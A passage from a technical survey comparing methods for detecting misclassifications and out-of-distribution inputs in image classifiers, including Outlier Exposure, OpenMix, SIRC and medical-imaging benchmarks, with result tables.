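Outlier Exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich published in 2019, adds a second set of images to the training, none of which show a known class. The network learns to spread its probability evenly on them. The loss is

average of −log p_y over the training images + λ × average of KL(U ‖ p) over the outliers

where p_y is the probability of the correct class, U gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K, and KL(U ‖ p) = −log K − (1/K) Σ log p_k. The second term is zero when the probabilities are equal. An outlier with logits of 5, 2 and 1, and so a confidence of 0.936, adds a penalty of 1.30 before the multiplication by λ.

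Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *OpenMix*, tested whether Outlier Exposure also helps a network recognise its mistakes. They trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 300,000 other photographs as outliers, and used MSP as the score for both OOD detection and misclassification detection. Outlier Exposure was very effective at OOD detection. For a Wide ResNet, it cut the average FPR95 over six OOD sets from 40.83% to 3.49% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.53% to 49.02% on CIFAR-100. But misclassification detection got worse for every network, as the next table shows. The AURCs are multiplied by 1,000, and lower is better for both measures.

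| Network | FPR95, CIFAR-10, ordinary | FPR95, CIFAR-10, with outliers | AURC, CIFAR-100, ordinary | AURC, CIFAR-100, with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 43.33 | 46.89 | 89.05 | 103.06 |
| Wide ResNet | 30.15 | 38.78 | 46.84 | 58.05 |
| DenseNet | 38.64 | 45.86 | 66.11 | 86.96 |

Part of the rise in AURC comes from lower accuracy. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also reports the excess AURC, which removes that part. For the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, the excess AURC rose from 27.01 to 34.29, so about two-thirds of the increase in AURC comes from a worse ranking. On CIFAR-10, the same network's AUROC for finding mistakes hardly changed (93.14% and 93.09%), although its FPR95 rose by 8.6 points. FPR95 depends on the correct predictions with the lowest confidence, so the damage on CIFAR-10 seems limited to that end of the ranking.

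### How outliers mix right and wrong predictions

Zhu and colleagues observed that Outlier Exposure lowers the average confidence of correct predictions. This alone would not matter, since lowering every confidence by the same factor leaves the order unchanged. They argue that the confidences of right predictions move closer to those of mistakes, and they trace this to the final-layer features. Their measure, feature space uniformity, is

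average distance between two inputs of the same class / average distance between two class averages

If two images of the same class are 4 units apart on average and two class averages are 8 units apart, the ratio is 0.5. Outlier Exposure lowered this ratio, meaning the classes became tighter relative to the distances between them. This should help OOD detection because it leaves more empty space between classes for outliers. But a misclassified image usually lies much closer to correctly classified images than an outlier does. When the network mistakes an unusual cat for a dog, the cat's features fall among those of real dogs, and a tighter dog cluster makes the cat harder to tell apart from them.

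The class averages also moved further apart under Outlier Exposure. This lowers the ratio even if the spread within each class stays the same, so the "squeezing" may partly be a change of scale. The experiment shows that training on outliers harms misclassification detection, but not that changes in the features cause the harm.

Zhu and colleagues use decision theory to explain why training a network's confidence to detect either mistakes or outliers can make it worse at detecting the other. The ideal score is the error probability for mistakes and the density ratio for outliers. Training that separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs pushes confidence on all in-distribution inputs in the same direction, whether the predictions are right or wrong.

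### A reject class and mixed images

OpenMix, the method that Zhu and colleagues propose instead, gives outliers a class of their own. It also blends each outlier x_out with a training image x:

x_mix = λx + (1 − λ)x_out

The label is blended in the same proportions as the image. An image that is 60% cat photograph and 40% outlier gets a target of 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "reject". The proportion λ varies at random but is usually near one half. After training, the score is the largest probability among the known classes.

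Zhu and colleagues tested the two changes separately on a ResNet-110. The table gives the AURC for finding mistakes, multiplied by 1,000.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.52 | 89.05 |
| Unmixed outliers, reject class | 9.55 | 94.31 |
| Mixed images, even spread over known classes | 12.38 | 99.86 |
| Mixed images, reject class (OpenMix) | 6.31 | 73.84 |

The last two rows use the same mixed images and differ only in the target for the outlier's share, so they are the best evidence that the even-spread target itself does damage. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the mixed images help because ordinary training puts few examples in the sparse regions between classes, where a network should be uncertain. Using random noise instead of photographs also helped, but less.

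On the Wide ResNet, OpenMix improved the detection of both mistakes and OOD inputs. For CIFAR-10, the FPR95 fell from 30.15% to 22.08% for mistakes and from 40.83% to 16.86% for OOD inputs. Outlier Exposure was still far better at detecting OOD inputs, with an FPR95 of 3.49%. On CIFAR-100, OpenMix lowered the AURC from 46.84 to 39.61, but about half of this gain came from higher accuracy.

Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023) found the opposite for detecting mistakes. Their paper, *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, compared networks trained in five ways. One of these, LogitNorm, divides the logit vector by its length during training, so that the network cannot lower its loss just by making the logits larger. The table gives the FPR95, in per cent, for detecting mistakes with MSP.

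| Network | Ordinary | LogitNorm | OpenMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 32.7 | 39.6 | 57.5 |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-100 | 45.1 | 66.4 | 52.7 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 25.8 | 30.5 | 40.4 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 42.9 | 58.3 | 46.0 |

OpenMix was worse than ordinary training in all four cases. It also lowered accuracy in three of them, whereas it raised accuracy in all six of Zhu and colleagues' comparisons. The training may therefore have differed between the two papers, but neither paper establishes why the results differ. Dadalto and colleagues also object that the OpenMix paper compares combinations of a training method and a score on networks with different error rates, and that it leaves some scores' settings untuned. OpenMix was still worse with their own score, which learns which pairs of classes a network tends to confuse. On the DenseNet-121 for CIFAR-10, that score's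 FPR95 was 31.6% with OpenMix and 18.3% with ordinary training.

Both groups found that LogitNorm improves OOD detection but worsens the detection of mistakes. On Zhu and colleagues' ResNet-110 for CIFAR-100, it raised the AUROC for OOD detection from 74.2% to 82.5% and lowered the AUROC for mistakes from 84.9% to 79.6%. LogitNorm doesn't use outliers in training, so this tradeoff can occur without them.

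### Calibration methods

Several training methods aim to make confidence match accuracy on ID inputs. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng et al., 2023) found that many of these methods make mistakes harder to detect. A ResNet-110 trained normally on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 90.8% for detecting mistakes. Label smoothing lowered it to 81.9%. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, lowered it to 86.9%. Focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently, barely changed it, at 90.7%.

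With ten classes and a smoothing factor of 0.1, label smoothing lowers the target for the correct class from 1 to 0.91 and raises the target for each of the others from 0 to 0.01. Ordinary training keeps raising the confidence of easy examples, while difficult ones lag behind. With smoothing, raising the confidence above 0.91 increases the loss, so easy and difficult examples end up with similar confidences.

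Zhu and colleagues relate this to a known decomposition of the loss. One part, the calibration loss, measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. Another, the grouping loss, measures how much the true probabilities differ among inputs with the same confidence. The score cannot rank these inputs against each other. In their experiments, label smoothing improved calibration but increased the grouping loss.

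The size of the harm varies. On CIFAR-100, focal loss cut the ResNet-110's expected calibration error from 14.98% to 5.66%, while the network's AUROC for detecting mistakes fell by only 0.3 points. Mixup made the same network's confidence ranking worse, but it also raised accuracy, so AURC improved slightly, from 89.05 to 87.39. The general pattern also appeared with two standard ResNets on ImageNet.

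### Flat minima

Zhu and colleagues noticed that late in ordinary training, accuracy can keep rising while the AUROC for detecting mistakes falls. To address this, they look for a flat minimum, a set of weights where the training loss stays low even after small changes to the weights. They reason that a prediction with a large lead over the other classes will stay the same after such changes, while one with a small lead may not, so they expect flatter minima to separate right and wrong predictions more clearly.

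They combine two existing techniques. Sharpness-aware minimisation first moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest:

ε = ρ × gradient / length of the gradient

Sharpness-aware minimization shifts the weights slightly in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. Stochastic weight averaging then averages the weights from many points late in training.

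For the ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, the combination raised the AUROC for mistakes from 90.1% to 94.1% and cut the expected calibration error from 3.83% to 0.45%. Calibration can therefore improve without making the ranking worse.

The next table gives Zhu and colleagues' AUROCs, in per cent, for the Wide ResNet, all with MSP as the score. It includes results for the penalty from *Confidence-Aware Learning for Deep Neural Networks*, which ties the network's confidence on each example to how often it classified that example correctly during training.

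| Training | Mistakes, CIFAR-10 | OOD, CIFAR-10 | Mistakes, CIFAR-100 | OOD, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1 | 92.3 | 88.5 | 78.0 |
| Outlier Exposure | 93.1 | 98.6 | 86.4 | 90.1 |
| LogitNorm | 91.1 | 97.5 | 82.2 | 86.6 |
| Ranking penalty | 94.4 | 93.7 | 89.0 | 76.8 |
| OpenMix | 94.8 | 96.9 | 89.1 | 84.9 |
| Flat minima | 95.7 | 96.2 | 89.9 | 81.5 |

On CIFAR-100, the two methods with the highest AUROCs for detecting OOD inputs had the lowest AUROCs for detecting mistakes. The ranking penalty had a smaller effect in the opposite direction. OpenMix and training for flat minima improved detection of both, so the conflict can be avoided, although neither matched Outlier Exposure on OOD inputs.

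The gain from flat minima on OOD inputs is less reliable than it looks from the table. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-110's AUROC fell from 74.2% to 72.9%. For the DenseNet, one paper reports a slight rise from 76.8% to 77.6%, while another by the same group reports a fall to 71.3%. The theory is also weaker for OOD detection. Zhu and colleagues use a bound on the expected error to argue that a flat minimum brings the network closer to the ideal classifier, which should help both tasks. But even an ideal classifier's probabilities do not contain the density ratio that OOD detection needs.

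### Noise and adversarial noise

Hein and colleagues tried to reduce overconfidence on inputs far from the training data without using any additional photographs. Their first method, CEDA (confidence enhancing data augmentation), fills half of each training batch with blurred noise and penalises the network's largest log-probability on that noise. Like the penalty in Outlier Exposure, this one is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability.

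The second, ACET (adversarial confidence enhanced training), alters each noise image to make the network as confident as possible, then penalises the confidence on the altered image. Each pixel can change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives mean confidence in per cent for a network trained on CIFAR-10.

| Test images | Ordinary | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
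| Blurred noise | 82.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Adversarial noise | 100.0 | 98.5 | 11.2 |
| House numbers | 80.0 | 32.7 | 26.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4 | 76.1 | 76.4 |
| Classrooms | 73.8 | 73.5 | 74.5 |

CEDA lowered confidence on noise to 10%, the value expected when probability is spread evenly over ten classes, but small changes to the noise raised confidence almost to its original level. ACET prevented most of this rise. It also reduced the share of scaled and clipped noise images that received a confidence above 95%. That share fell from 99.9% to 3.4% for a network trained on CIFAR-10, but only to 50.2% from the same starting point for one trained on house numbers.

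The effect on real photographs was uneven. Confidence on house numbers fell sharply, and ACET raised the AUROC for detecting them from 85.0% to 98.1%. Confidence hardly changed on CIFAR-100 images and photographs of classrooms, and neither method raised the AUROC for these. Hein and colleagues note that confidence is harder to reduce on images that are structured like the training data. Training on noise thus corrected confidence on inputs that resemble noise in some way, but did little to correct it on new kinds of object.

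Mean confidence on CIFAR-10's own test images also stayed the same, whereas Outlier Exposure lowered confidence on correct predictions. Both methods train the network to spread its probability evenly across classes on outliers, so how far confidence falls on in-distribution images may depend on how much the outliers resemble the training images. This remains a hypothesis, because Hein and colleagues did not test how well the networks ranked their mistakes.

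Training a model to withstand altered outliers does not protect it against altered ID inputs. In a two-dimensional example in *HALO* (2025), classification and detection became robust to such changes only when the model was trained on worst-case versions of both ID inputs and outliers.

### Do compact features help OOD detection?

Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, found that tightening each class's features directly made OOD detection worse, though it should help if Outlier Exposure works by tightening them. Ray trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with CenterLoss, an extra term in the training loss that pulls each input's features towards its class average. The detector combines Mahalanobis distance with two other scores in a small extra network, which Ray trained on house numbers and noise.

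CenterLoss raised the distance between classes from 2.5 to 7.5 times the spread within them. It lowered the average OOD AUROC from 94.83% to 93.66%, while accuracy rose slightly, from 93.11% to 93.40%. Ray suggests that very tight clusters distort the estimate of feature covariance that Mahalanobis distance relies on, and may leave outliers closer to the known classes.

The drop of 1.17 points comes from a single run of each version. Five runs with CenterLoss had averages between 92.09% and 94.48%, so chance could explain much of the drop. The result on 50 unrelated CIFAR-100 classes is more convincing, because the AUROC fell from 90.79% to 89.55% and the five runs had a standard deviation of only 0.39 points. These classes also weren't used to train the detector. Ray did not test misclassification detection.

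The two findings are less contradictory than they look. Outlier Exposure makes the classes more compact, but it also trains the network to reject thousands of images, and those images could account for the whole improvement. CenterLoss changes compactness without adding outliers, so it tests the effect of compactness more directly. The starting points also differ, because Ray's network without CenterLoss already used label smoothing, which Zhu and colleagues say compresses features. His experiment therefore probably compares compact classes with very compact ones. OpenMix raised the feature ratio and still detected OOD inputs better than ordinary training, which is further evidence that compact classes are not necessary.

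Zhu and colleagues expect both extremes of compactness to be harmful. They argue that moderately tightening the clusters reduces the overlap between known classes and outliers, but tightening them too much makes the network map most outliers into the known classes. They expect misclassification detection to need looser clusters, with some middle range acceptable for both tasks. They placed several training methods on a scale from loose to tight, and their results were consistent with this pattern, but they did not vary compactness on its own.

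Other researchers discuss the same question in terms of neural collapse. Late in training, each class's features tend to shrink towards their average, and the averages spread out evenly. *BootOOD* (2025) treats this structure as useful for OOD detection. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that it helps classification but makes detectors blind to simple geometric structures. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) describes a trade-off in which well-separated classes can help detection, but compressing each class may remove features that the network needs for new data.

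*Controlling Neural Collapse* cites a 2022 paper by Haas, Yolland and Rabus as evidence that collapse can help OOD detection, but *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites the same paper as evidence that near-collapsed features harm it. The 2022 paper's title links collapse with improved detection.

Compactness therefore does not reliably help or harm OOD detection. Tightening the known classes helps only if unfamiliar inputs stay outside them, and training on known classes alone does not penalize the network for placing those inputs inside. Suppose ID features lie 1 unit from their class average and an outlier's features lie 3 units away. If training halves both distances, the outlier is still farther away. If training removes the features that set the outlier apart, the outlier moves into the cluster and feature overlap gets worse. The effect of compactness also depends on the score. Claros-Olivares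 and Brockmeier found that scores based on feature direction did best on a network with tight clusters.

### Recent methods for both tasks

*Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends the use of artificial counterexamples to models that match images with text. Its method uses text to construct negative examples and pushes their features away from the descriptions of the known classes. The method is designed to detect misclassifications, but it also lowered the average FPR95 by 4.48% and raised the AUROC by 0.64% on four OOD sets for ImageNet. Methods that adapt such models only to raise accuracy did not necessarily improve OOD detection.

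Good results on separate tests for mistakes and outliers do not guarantee that one threshold will work for both. A network might rank correct predictions above mistakes and ID inputs above outliers, yet need a higher threshold to reject the outliers than to reject the mistakes. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) makes this criticism of an earlier method that aims to handle both kinds of failure but was tested on ID and OOD data separately. The results for OpenMix and flat minima have the same limitation.

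## Systems that use two scores together

A network trained for both tasks still has to rank mistakes and outliers with a single score. A system can instead keep an ordinary network and use two scores, one for mistakes and one for outliers. In theory, the best rule is a weighted sum of the error probability and the density ratio, but practical systems have neither quantity and must combine rougher substitutes.

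### Two thresholds on seven inputs

The simplest combination gives each score its own threshold. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* calls this double scoring. The system accepts a prediction only if

s_ID ≥ τ_ID and s_OOD ≥ τ_OOD

where s_ID is a confidence score such as MSP, s_OOD is higher for more familiar inputs, and the two τ are the thresholds.

In the opening seven-input example, MSP ranked the ID mistakes perfectly but gave both OOD inputs scores above 0.90. The next table adds an invented familiarity score, with thresholds of 0.80 for MSP and 0.50 for familiarity.

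| Input | MSP | Familiarity | MSP alone | Familiarity alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID, right | 0.99 | 0.80 | accept | accept | accept |
| ID, right | 0.95 | 0.60 | accept | accept | accept |
| ID, right | 0.90 | 0.90 | accept | accept | accept |
| ID, wrong | 0.70 | 0.70 | reject | accept | reject |
| ID, wrong | 0.60 | 0.85 | reject | accept | reject |
| OOD | 0.97 | 0.20 | accept | reject | reject |
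| OOD | 0.92 | 0.30 | accept | reject | reject |

The familiarity score separates OOD from ID inputs perfectly, but its AUROC for finding mistakes is 50%. Each score alone accepts two predictions that the system should reject, while both scores together accept exactly the three correct predictions.

To measure this, the paper uses the F1 score, 2PR / (P + R). Precision P is the share of accepted predictions that are correct, and recall R is the share of all ID inputs that are both accepted and classified correctly. DS-F1 is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves. In the example, the best F1 is 0.60 with either score alone and 0.75 with both together. No rule could exceed 0.75, because the classifier gets only three of the five ID inputs right.

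DS-AURC is an average of error rates over all shares of ID inputs accepted. For each share, it uses the lowest error rate that any pair of thresholds achieves, counting accepted OOD inputs as errors. In the example, the average is 0.13, the same as MSP's AURC without the OOD inputs, because the familiarity threshold removes those inputs. With MSP alone, the average is 0.36.

Separate thresholds cannot combine weak evidence from two scores. With costs of 0.2, the ideal weighted sum rejected an input that was somewhat ambiguous (error probability 0.25) and somewhat unfamiliar (density ratio 0.4). If the density ratio were zero, the error probability would have to exceed 0.33 for rejection, and if the error probability were zero, the density ratio would have to exceed 1. A system that used 0.33 and 1 as separate thresholds would accept the input because it exceeds neither.

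### How SIRC combines the scores

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, proposed a single combined score, the softmax information retaining combination (SIRC):

C = −(S_max − S_1)(1 + exp(−b(S_2 − a)))

S_1 is a softmax score with a maximum of S_max, and S_2 is a second score that should be lower for OOD inputs. With MSP as S_1, the maximum is 1. The system multiplies 1 − MSP, a measure of doubt, by the factor in the second bracket and rejects the input if the product exceeds a threshold.

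Xia and Bouganis set a to three standard deviations below the average of S_2 on ID data, and b to one divided by the standard deviation. An ID input with an average S_2 has a factor of 1 + exp(−3) ≈ 1.05, which barely changes its score. The factor rises to 2 at three standard deviations below the average and to about 8.4 at five, so SIRC can keep MSP's ranking of ordinary mistakes while penalising unfamiliar inputs.

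Suppose the system rejects any input with a product above 0.3. The table shows how low the second score must be for rejection.

| MSP | Doubt | Factor needed | Second score needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | none | any value |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 1.4 standard deviations below average |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 3 | 3.7 below |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 30 | 6.4 below |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 3,000 | 11.0 below |

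The second score matters mainly when softmax confidence is high, because it can change a decision only for inputs that the system would accept on softmax confidence alone. The system rejects low-confidence inputs anyway. The second score has less influence as confidence approaches 1, and an input with a confidence of exactly 1 always passes. Xia and Bouganis describe the second score as most active where both scores are low, but that describes how the combined score responds to its parts, not which decisions the second score can change.

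### Results on ImageNet images

In *Augmenting the Softmax with Additional Confidence Scores for Improved Selective Classification*, Xia and Bouganis (2024) tested SIRC on networks trained on 200 ImageNet classes, with ten OOD sets. One of their second scores, the residual, measures how much of the final-layer feature vector lies outside the main directions in which training features vary. They also tested ViM, which adds the residual to energy. The table gives percentages for a ResNet-50, averaged over five training runs.

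| Score | AUROC, right vs wrong ID | AUROC, right ID vs OOD | FPR95, right ID vs OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.4 | 91.5 | 41.3 |
| SIRC, MSP and residual | 90.4 | 92.9 | 33.6 |
| Entropy | 90.1 | 92.3 | 36.1 |
| SIRC, entropy and residual | 90.1 | 93.8 | 28.4 |
| Residual | 47.6 | 58.4 | 79.7 |
| Energy | 82.1 | 92.7 | 32.6 |
| ViM | 80.6 | 92.9 | 35.7 |

SIRC, which combines two complementary scores, improved OOD detection without getting noticeably worse at detecting mistakes. Energy and ViM detected OOD inputs about as well as SIRC with MSP, but were 8 to 10 points worse at detecting mistakes.

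The average hides large differences between OOD sets. The next table gives the FPR95 for five of them, in per cent.

| OOD images | MSP | SIRC, MSP and residual | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 56.8 | 11.0 | 0.3 |
| Textures | 36.6 | 19.8 | 7.6 |
| Plants and animals | 33.2 | 33.6 | 57.0 |
| Colonoscopy frames | 26.5 | 27.3 | 44.6 |
| Similar ImageNet classes | 59.7 | 60.0 | 80.3 |

Noise and textures account for about 81% of SIRC's total improvement over MSP across the ten sets. On the colonoscopy frames, the residual was worse than chance, with an AUROC of 38.1%. SIRC lost less than one point there, while ViM did much worse than MSP. SIRC's design therefore limits the harm from a poor second score, but it cannot supply information that the score lacks.

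Xia and Bouganis found that no second score helped on every OOD set, so they extended SIRC to SIRC+, which multiplies the doubt by a separate factor for each of several second scores. If the residual misses an unfamiliar image, the distance to its nearest neighbours among the training features may still catch it. SIRC+ gave more consistent gains, with a slight further loss in detecting mistakes. But none of the second scores helped much with new classes that closely resemble known ones, such as crickets and grasshoppers.

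The benefit also depends on how many OOD inputs the system receives and how large the penalty is for accepting them. MSP was best when ID mistakes accounted for most of the total penalty. The other methods improved relative to MSP as OOD inputs became more common or more heavily penalized, but energy and ViM never outperformed it on the sets closest to ImageNet.

### Multiplying or adding

Xia and Bouganis rejected a simple weighted sum because, with their second scores, it improved the detection of outliers but worsened the detection of mistakes. Franc and colleagues prove that when the two scores are the exact error probability e and density ratio g, a weighted sum is optimal and SIRC is not. These results can both hold because a feature score such as the residual is not a density ratio.

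The difference is easier to see if S_2 equals −log g and b is 1. The exponential term is then a constant k times g, and the two rejection scores are

SIRC: e + k e g

ideal sum: e + k g

SIRC multiplies the density ratio g by the error probability e, so it can miss an outlier with a very low error probability. With k = 1, a familiar input with e = 0.01 and g = 0.1 gets a SIRC score of 0.011. An outlier with e = 0.0001 and g = 100 gets 0.0101, so it ranks as slightly safer than the familiar input. The ideal sum gives the familiar input 0.11 and the outlier about 100.

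*Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) had already proposed adding any mistake score to a weighted OOD score. How well this works depends on how closely the two scores approximate the ideal ones. Franc and colleagues suggest learning the density ratio from an unlabelled mixture of ID and OOD inputs, which a system could record while in use. This avoids labelling OOD inputs, but the system must still receive some before it can learn to reject them.

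### Pairing MSP with other scores

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* paired MSP with 18 other scores on the OpenOOD benchmark, using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and a transformer trained on ImageNet. The table gives AURC for single scores and DS-AURC for pairs, both multiplied by 1,000. Lower values are better, and they can be compared only within a row.

| Test | MSP alone | Best single score | Best pair with MSP |
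|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, near-OOD | 202.6 | 198.5 | 196.5 |
| CIFAR-100, far-OOD | 368.1 | 336.0 | 313.1 |
| ImageNet, near-OOD | 241.4 | 241.4 | 226.2 |
| ImageNet, far-OOD | 98.2 | 93.0 | 77.3 |

The best pair lowered the figure by 15% and 21% on far-OOD inputs compared with MSP alone, but by only 3% and 6% on near-OOD inputs. The best single scores on CIFAR-100 achieved part of this gain. On near-OOD inputs, the best single score was a version of SIRC, which itself combines two scores.

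On CIFAR-100's far-OOD inputs, GRAM was the worst score when used alone (548.6), but combining it with MSP gave the best result of any MSP pair (313.1). This fits Krumpl and colleagues' finding that GRAM detects OOD inputs well but is no better than chance at finding mistakes. On ImageNet, however, adding GRAM to MSP barely helped.

The gains in DS-F1 were much smaller. On far-OOD inputs, the best pair of scores raised it from 57.0% to 59.2% for CIFAR-100 and from 79.1% to 79.6% for ImageNet. Most second scores made no difference to DS-F1 on ImageNet, so they were effectively unused at the best pair of thresholds.

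One of the paper's supplementary tests gives results that are inconsistent with the paper's definitions. Swapping the roles of two scores should change nothing, because the system accepts an input only if both scores pass their thresholds. But on near-OOD inputs, MSP and ViM had a DS-F1 of 67.5% with MSP as the confidence score and 47.3% with the roles reversed. The calculation must have treated the two scores differently, perhaps by searching different ranges of thresholds.

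### Thresholds chosen in advance

DS-F1 is calculated using the thresholds that work best on the test labels. If one threshold is low enough for every input to pass, the result depends only on the other score. With a full search, DS-F1 therefore cannot be lower than the single-score F1, and DS-AURC has a similar guarantee. On a small test set, even a random second score could seem to help if some threshold happened to remove more errors than correct predictions.

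Developers have to set a deployed system's thresholds before it receives any outliers. In the seven-input example, a familiarity threshold of 0.50 works, but it would accept a new OOD input with a familiarity of 0.55 and an MSP of 0.97. DS-F1, whose thresholds are chosen after the outliers are known, would raise the threshold to 0.60 and reject that input.

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* tested this with MSP and ReAct, an OOD score that limits unusually large activations. The thresholds were chosen on CIFAR-100 validation images mixed with CIFAR-10 images, then applied to CIFAR-100 test images mixed with MNIST digits. The table gives F1 scores as percentages.

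| Thresholds chosen on | MSP alone | ReAct alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation images | 24.4 | 24.9 | 26.0 |
| Test images | 27.2 | 30.3 | 31.9 |

Adding the second score improved on the better single score by 1.1 points with thresholds fixed in advance and by 1.6 points with thresholds chosen on the test images. About two-thirds of the gain therefore remained when the thresholds were fixed in advance, though this is only one combination of scores and datasets.

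Fixing both thresholds in advance lowered the F1 by 5.9 points, far more than the second score had raised it, and left it below what ReAct alone achieved with a threshold chosen on the test images. The thresholds matched the test images poorly, since the best MSP threshold in the pair was 0.93 on the validation images but 0.37 on the test images. Xia and Bouganis avoid the need for sample outliers by choosing SIRC's threshold to accept 95% of correct predictions on labelled ID data. This sets the share of correct predictions the system keeps, but not the share of outliers it accepts.

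### Judging training methods with two scores

A joint measure can also help compare networks when one is better at finding mistakes and another at detecting OOD inputs. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* compares ordinary training with CutMix on CIFAR-100. The CutMix network was slightly more accurate and better at detecting MNIST digits with KL matching, a score that compares an input's class probabilities with typical ones for each class. But it was worse at ranking its mistakes, and the network with ordinary training did better on the joint measures DS-F1 and DS-AURC.

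That conclusion depends on the second score. The next table gives DS-AURC, multiplied by 1,000, on the full benchmark. OpenMax estimates the probability that an input belongs to an unknown class.

| Second score | Near-OOD, ordinary | Near-OOD, CutMix | Far-OOD, ordinary | Far-OOD, CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL matching | 199.2 | 247.0 | 351.1 | 390.8 |
| OpenMax | 201.8 | 248.0 | 365.9 | 350.2 |
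| Nearest neighbours | 197.3 | 216.6 | 334.7 | 312.5 |

Ordinary training did better than CutMix on near-OOD inputs with all three scores, but CutMix did better on far-OOD inputs with two of them. A joint measure therefore ranks combinations of a network and two scores, not networks alone.

The paper also proposes a training method, SURE+, which revises SURE, an earlier method for finding mistakes. With MSP alone, SURE improved the AURC on ID inputs from 61.6 to 44.6 but worsened the joint far-OOD figure from 367.6 to 393.3. SURE+ drops the ranking penalty from *Confidence-Aware Learning for Deep Neural Networks* and trains on images mixed with each other and with textures. It keeps the search for flat minima and uses a running average of the network's weights.

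On CIFAR-100, training with SURE+ lowered the ID figure to 39.4 and the joint far-OOD figure to 314.0, with MSP as the only score. Adding a nearest-neighbour score lowered the far-OOD figure to 252.9. On near-OOD inputs, SURE+ lowered DS-AURC from 202.4 to 173.5, and adding the best second score lowered it only to 169.0. SURE+ also raised accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7%, which accounts for part of the gain from training.

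Adding a second score sometimes improves near-OOD results substantially. With DINOv3, a large pre-trained transformer fine-tuned on ImageNet in the ordinary way, adding ReAct to MSP lowered the near-OOD DS-AURC by 13%, from 168.3 to 146.4. SURE+ with ReAct reached 144.7, but PixMix, a simpler method that also mixes training images with textures, reached 139.8 with Mahalanobis distance as the second score. SURE+ had the best far-OOD result, at 31.6.

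## Evidence from medicine and other applications

Most of the experiments so far used everyday photographs. Studies of medical images and videos find the same split between catching errors and catching unfamiliar inputs. But the best scores for catching unfamiliar inputs differ between fields. Scores based on features did best on several kinds of medical image but were close to chance on brain signals, where dropout did best.

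### Mistakes on medical images

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compared nine confidence scores on six datasets, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasound, tissue slides and retinal photographs. The scores included MC dropout, ensembles of three networks, a Laplace approximation and ConfidNet. None consistently beat softmax confidence at separating right predictions from wrong ones, and softmax confidence had an AUROC above 75% on every dataset.

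Bernhardt and colleagues used AUROC so that a more accurate classifier would not automatically look better at finding its mistakes. On images of kidney cells, for example, ensembles raised accuracy from 66.3% to 68.2%, but across the datasets they were not consistently better at separating mistakes from correct predictions. Bernhardt and colleagues conclude that progress on OOD detection does not necessarily help to find mistakes. However, they relied on earlier papers for evidence that these methods detect OOD inputs well, and did not test this on the medical images.

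Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, followed FD-Shifts in adding shifted images to their tests, which covered chest X-rays, skin lesions, cell microscopy and lung nodules. The shifts were artificial corruptions, images from another source, and unseen variants of a disease. The table gives some of the AURCs in per cent, where lower is better. Deep Gamblers is a training method that lets the network abstain.

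| Score | X-rays, ordinary | X-rays, other source | Lung nodules, ordinary | Lung nodules, unseen variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 15.3 | 23.1 | 6.69 | 12.1 |
| Softmax averaged over dropout passes | 14.9 | 22.1 | 5.80 | 11.5 |
| ConfidNet | 15.1 | 22.8 | 5.77 | 15.7 |
| Deep Gamblers with dropout | 14.4 | 24.4 | 3.97 | 12.9 |

No method beat softmax confidence in every test, but averaging over dropout passes was the best overall. It improved AURC in eight of thirteen comparisons, worsened it in one and left it unchanged in four. All four ties were on skin lesions, where the results with and without dropout match to every published digit, so dropout probably had no effect in that network. Some of the gain elsewhere may come from better accuracy, which also improves AURC.

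These averages hide opposite effects within one kind of shift. On chest X-rays, dropout made the results worse when the images were darkened and better when they were brightened. Every method did poorly on the unseen skin lesions. The AURC for softmax confidence rose from 0.5% on ordinary images to 49.3% on these lesions, and the best method's AURC was still 45.5%. The lesions were all either benign or malignant, so even this test did not include new classes.

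### Unfamiliar scans

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 OOD detection methods on three medical tasks. The networks classified cells in tumour slides, instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, and brain scans of people with or without Alzheimer's disease. The near-OOD inputs included cells from other kinds of tumour, instruments from other operations, and scans of brains with strokes or tumours. The table gives AUROCs in per cent. As before, ViM adds the residual to energy.

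| Score | Tumour cells | Surgical instruments | Brain scans | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViM | 62.7 | 81.1 | 98.4 | 80.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 63.2 | 76.5 | 96.2 | 78.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 61.6 | 55.4 | 97.7 | 71.6 |
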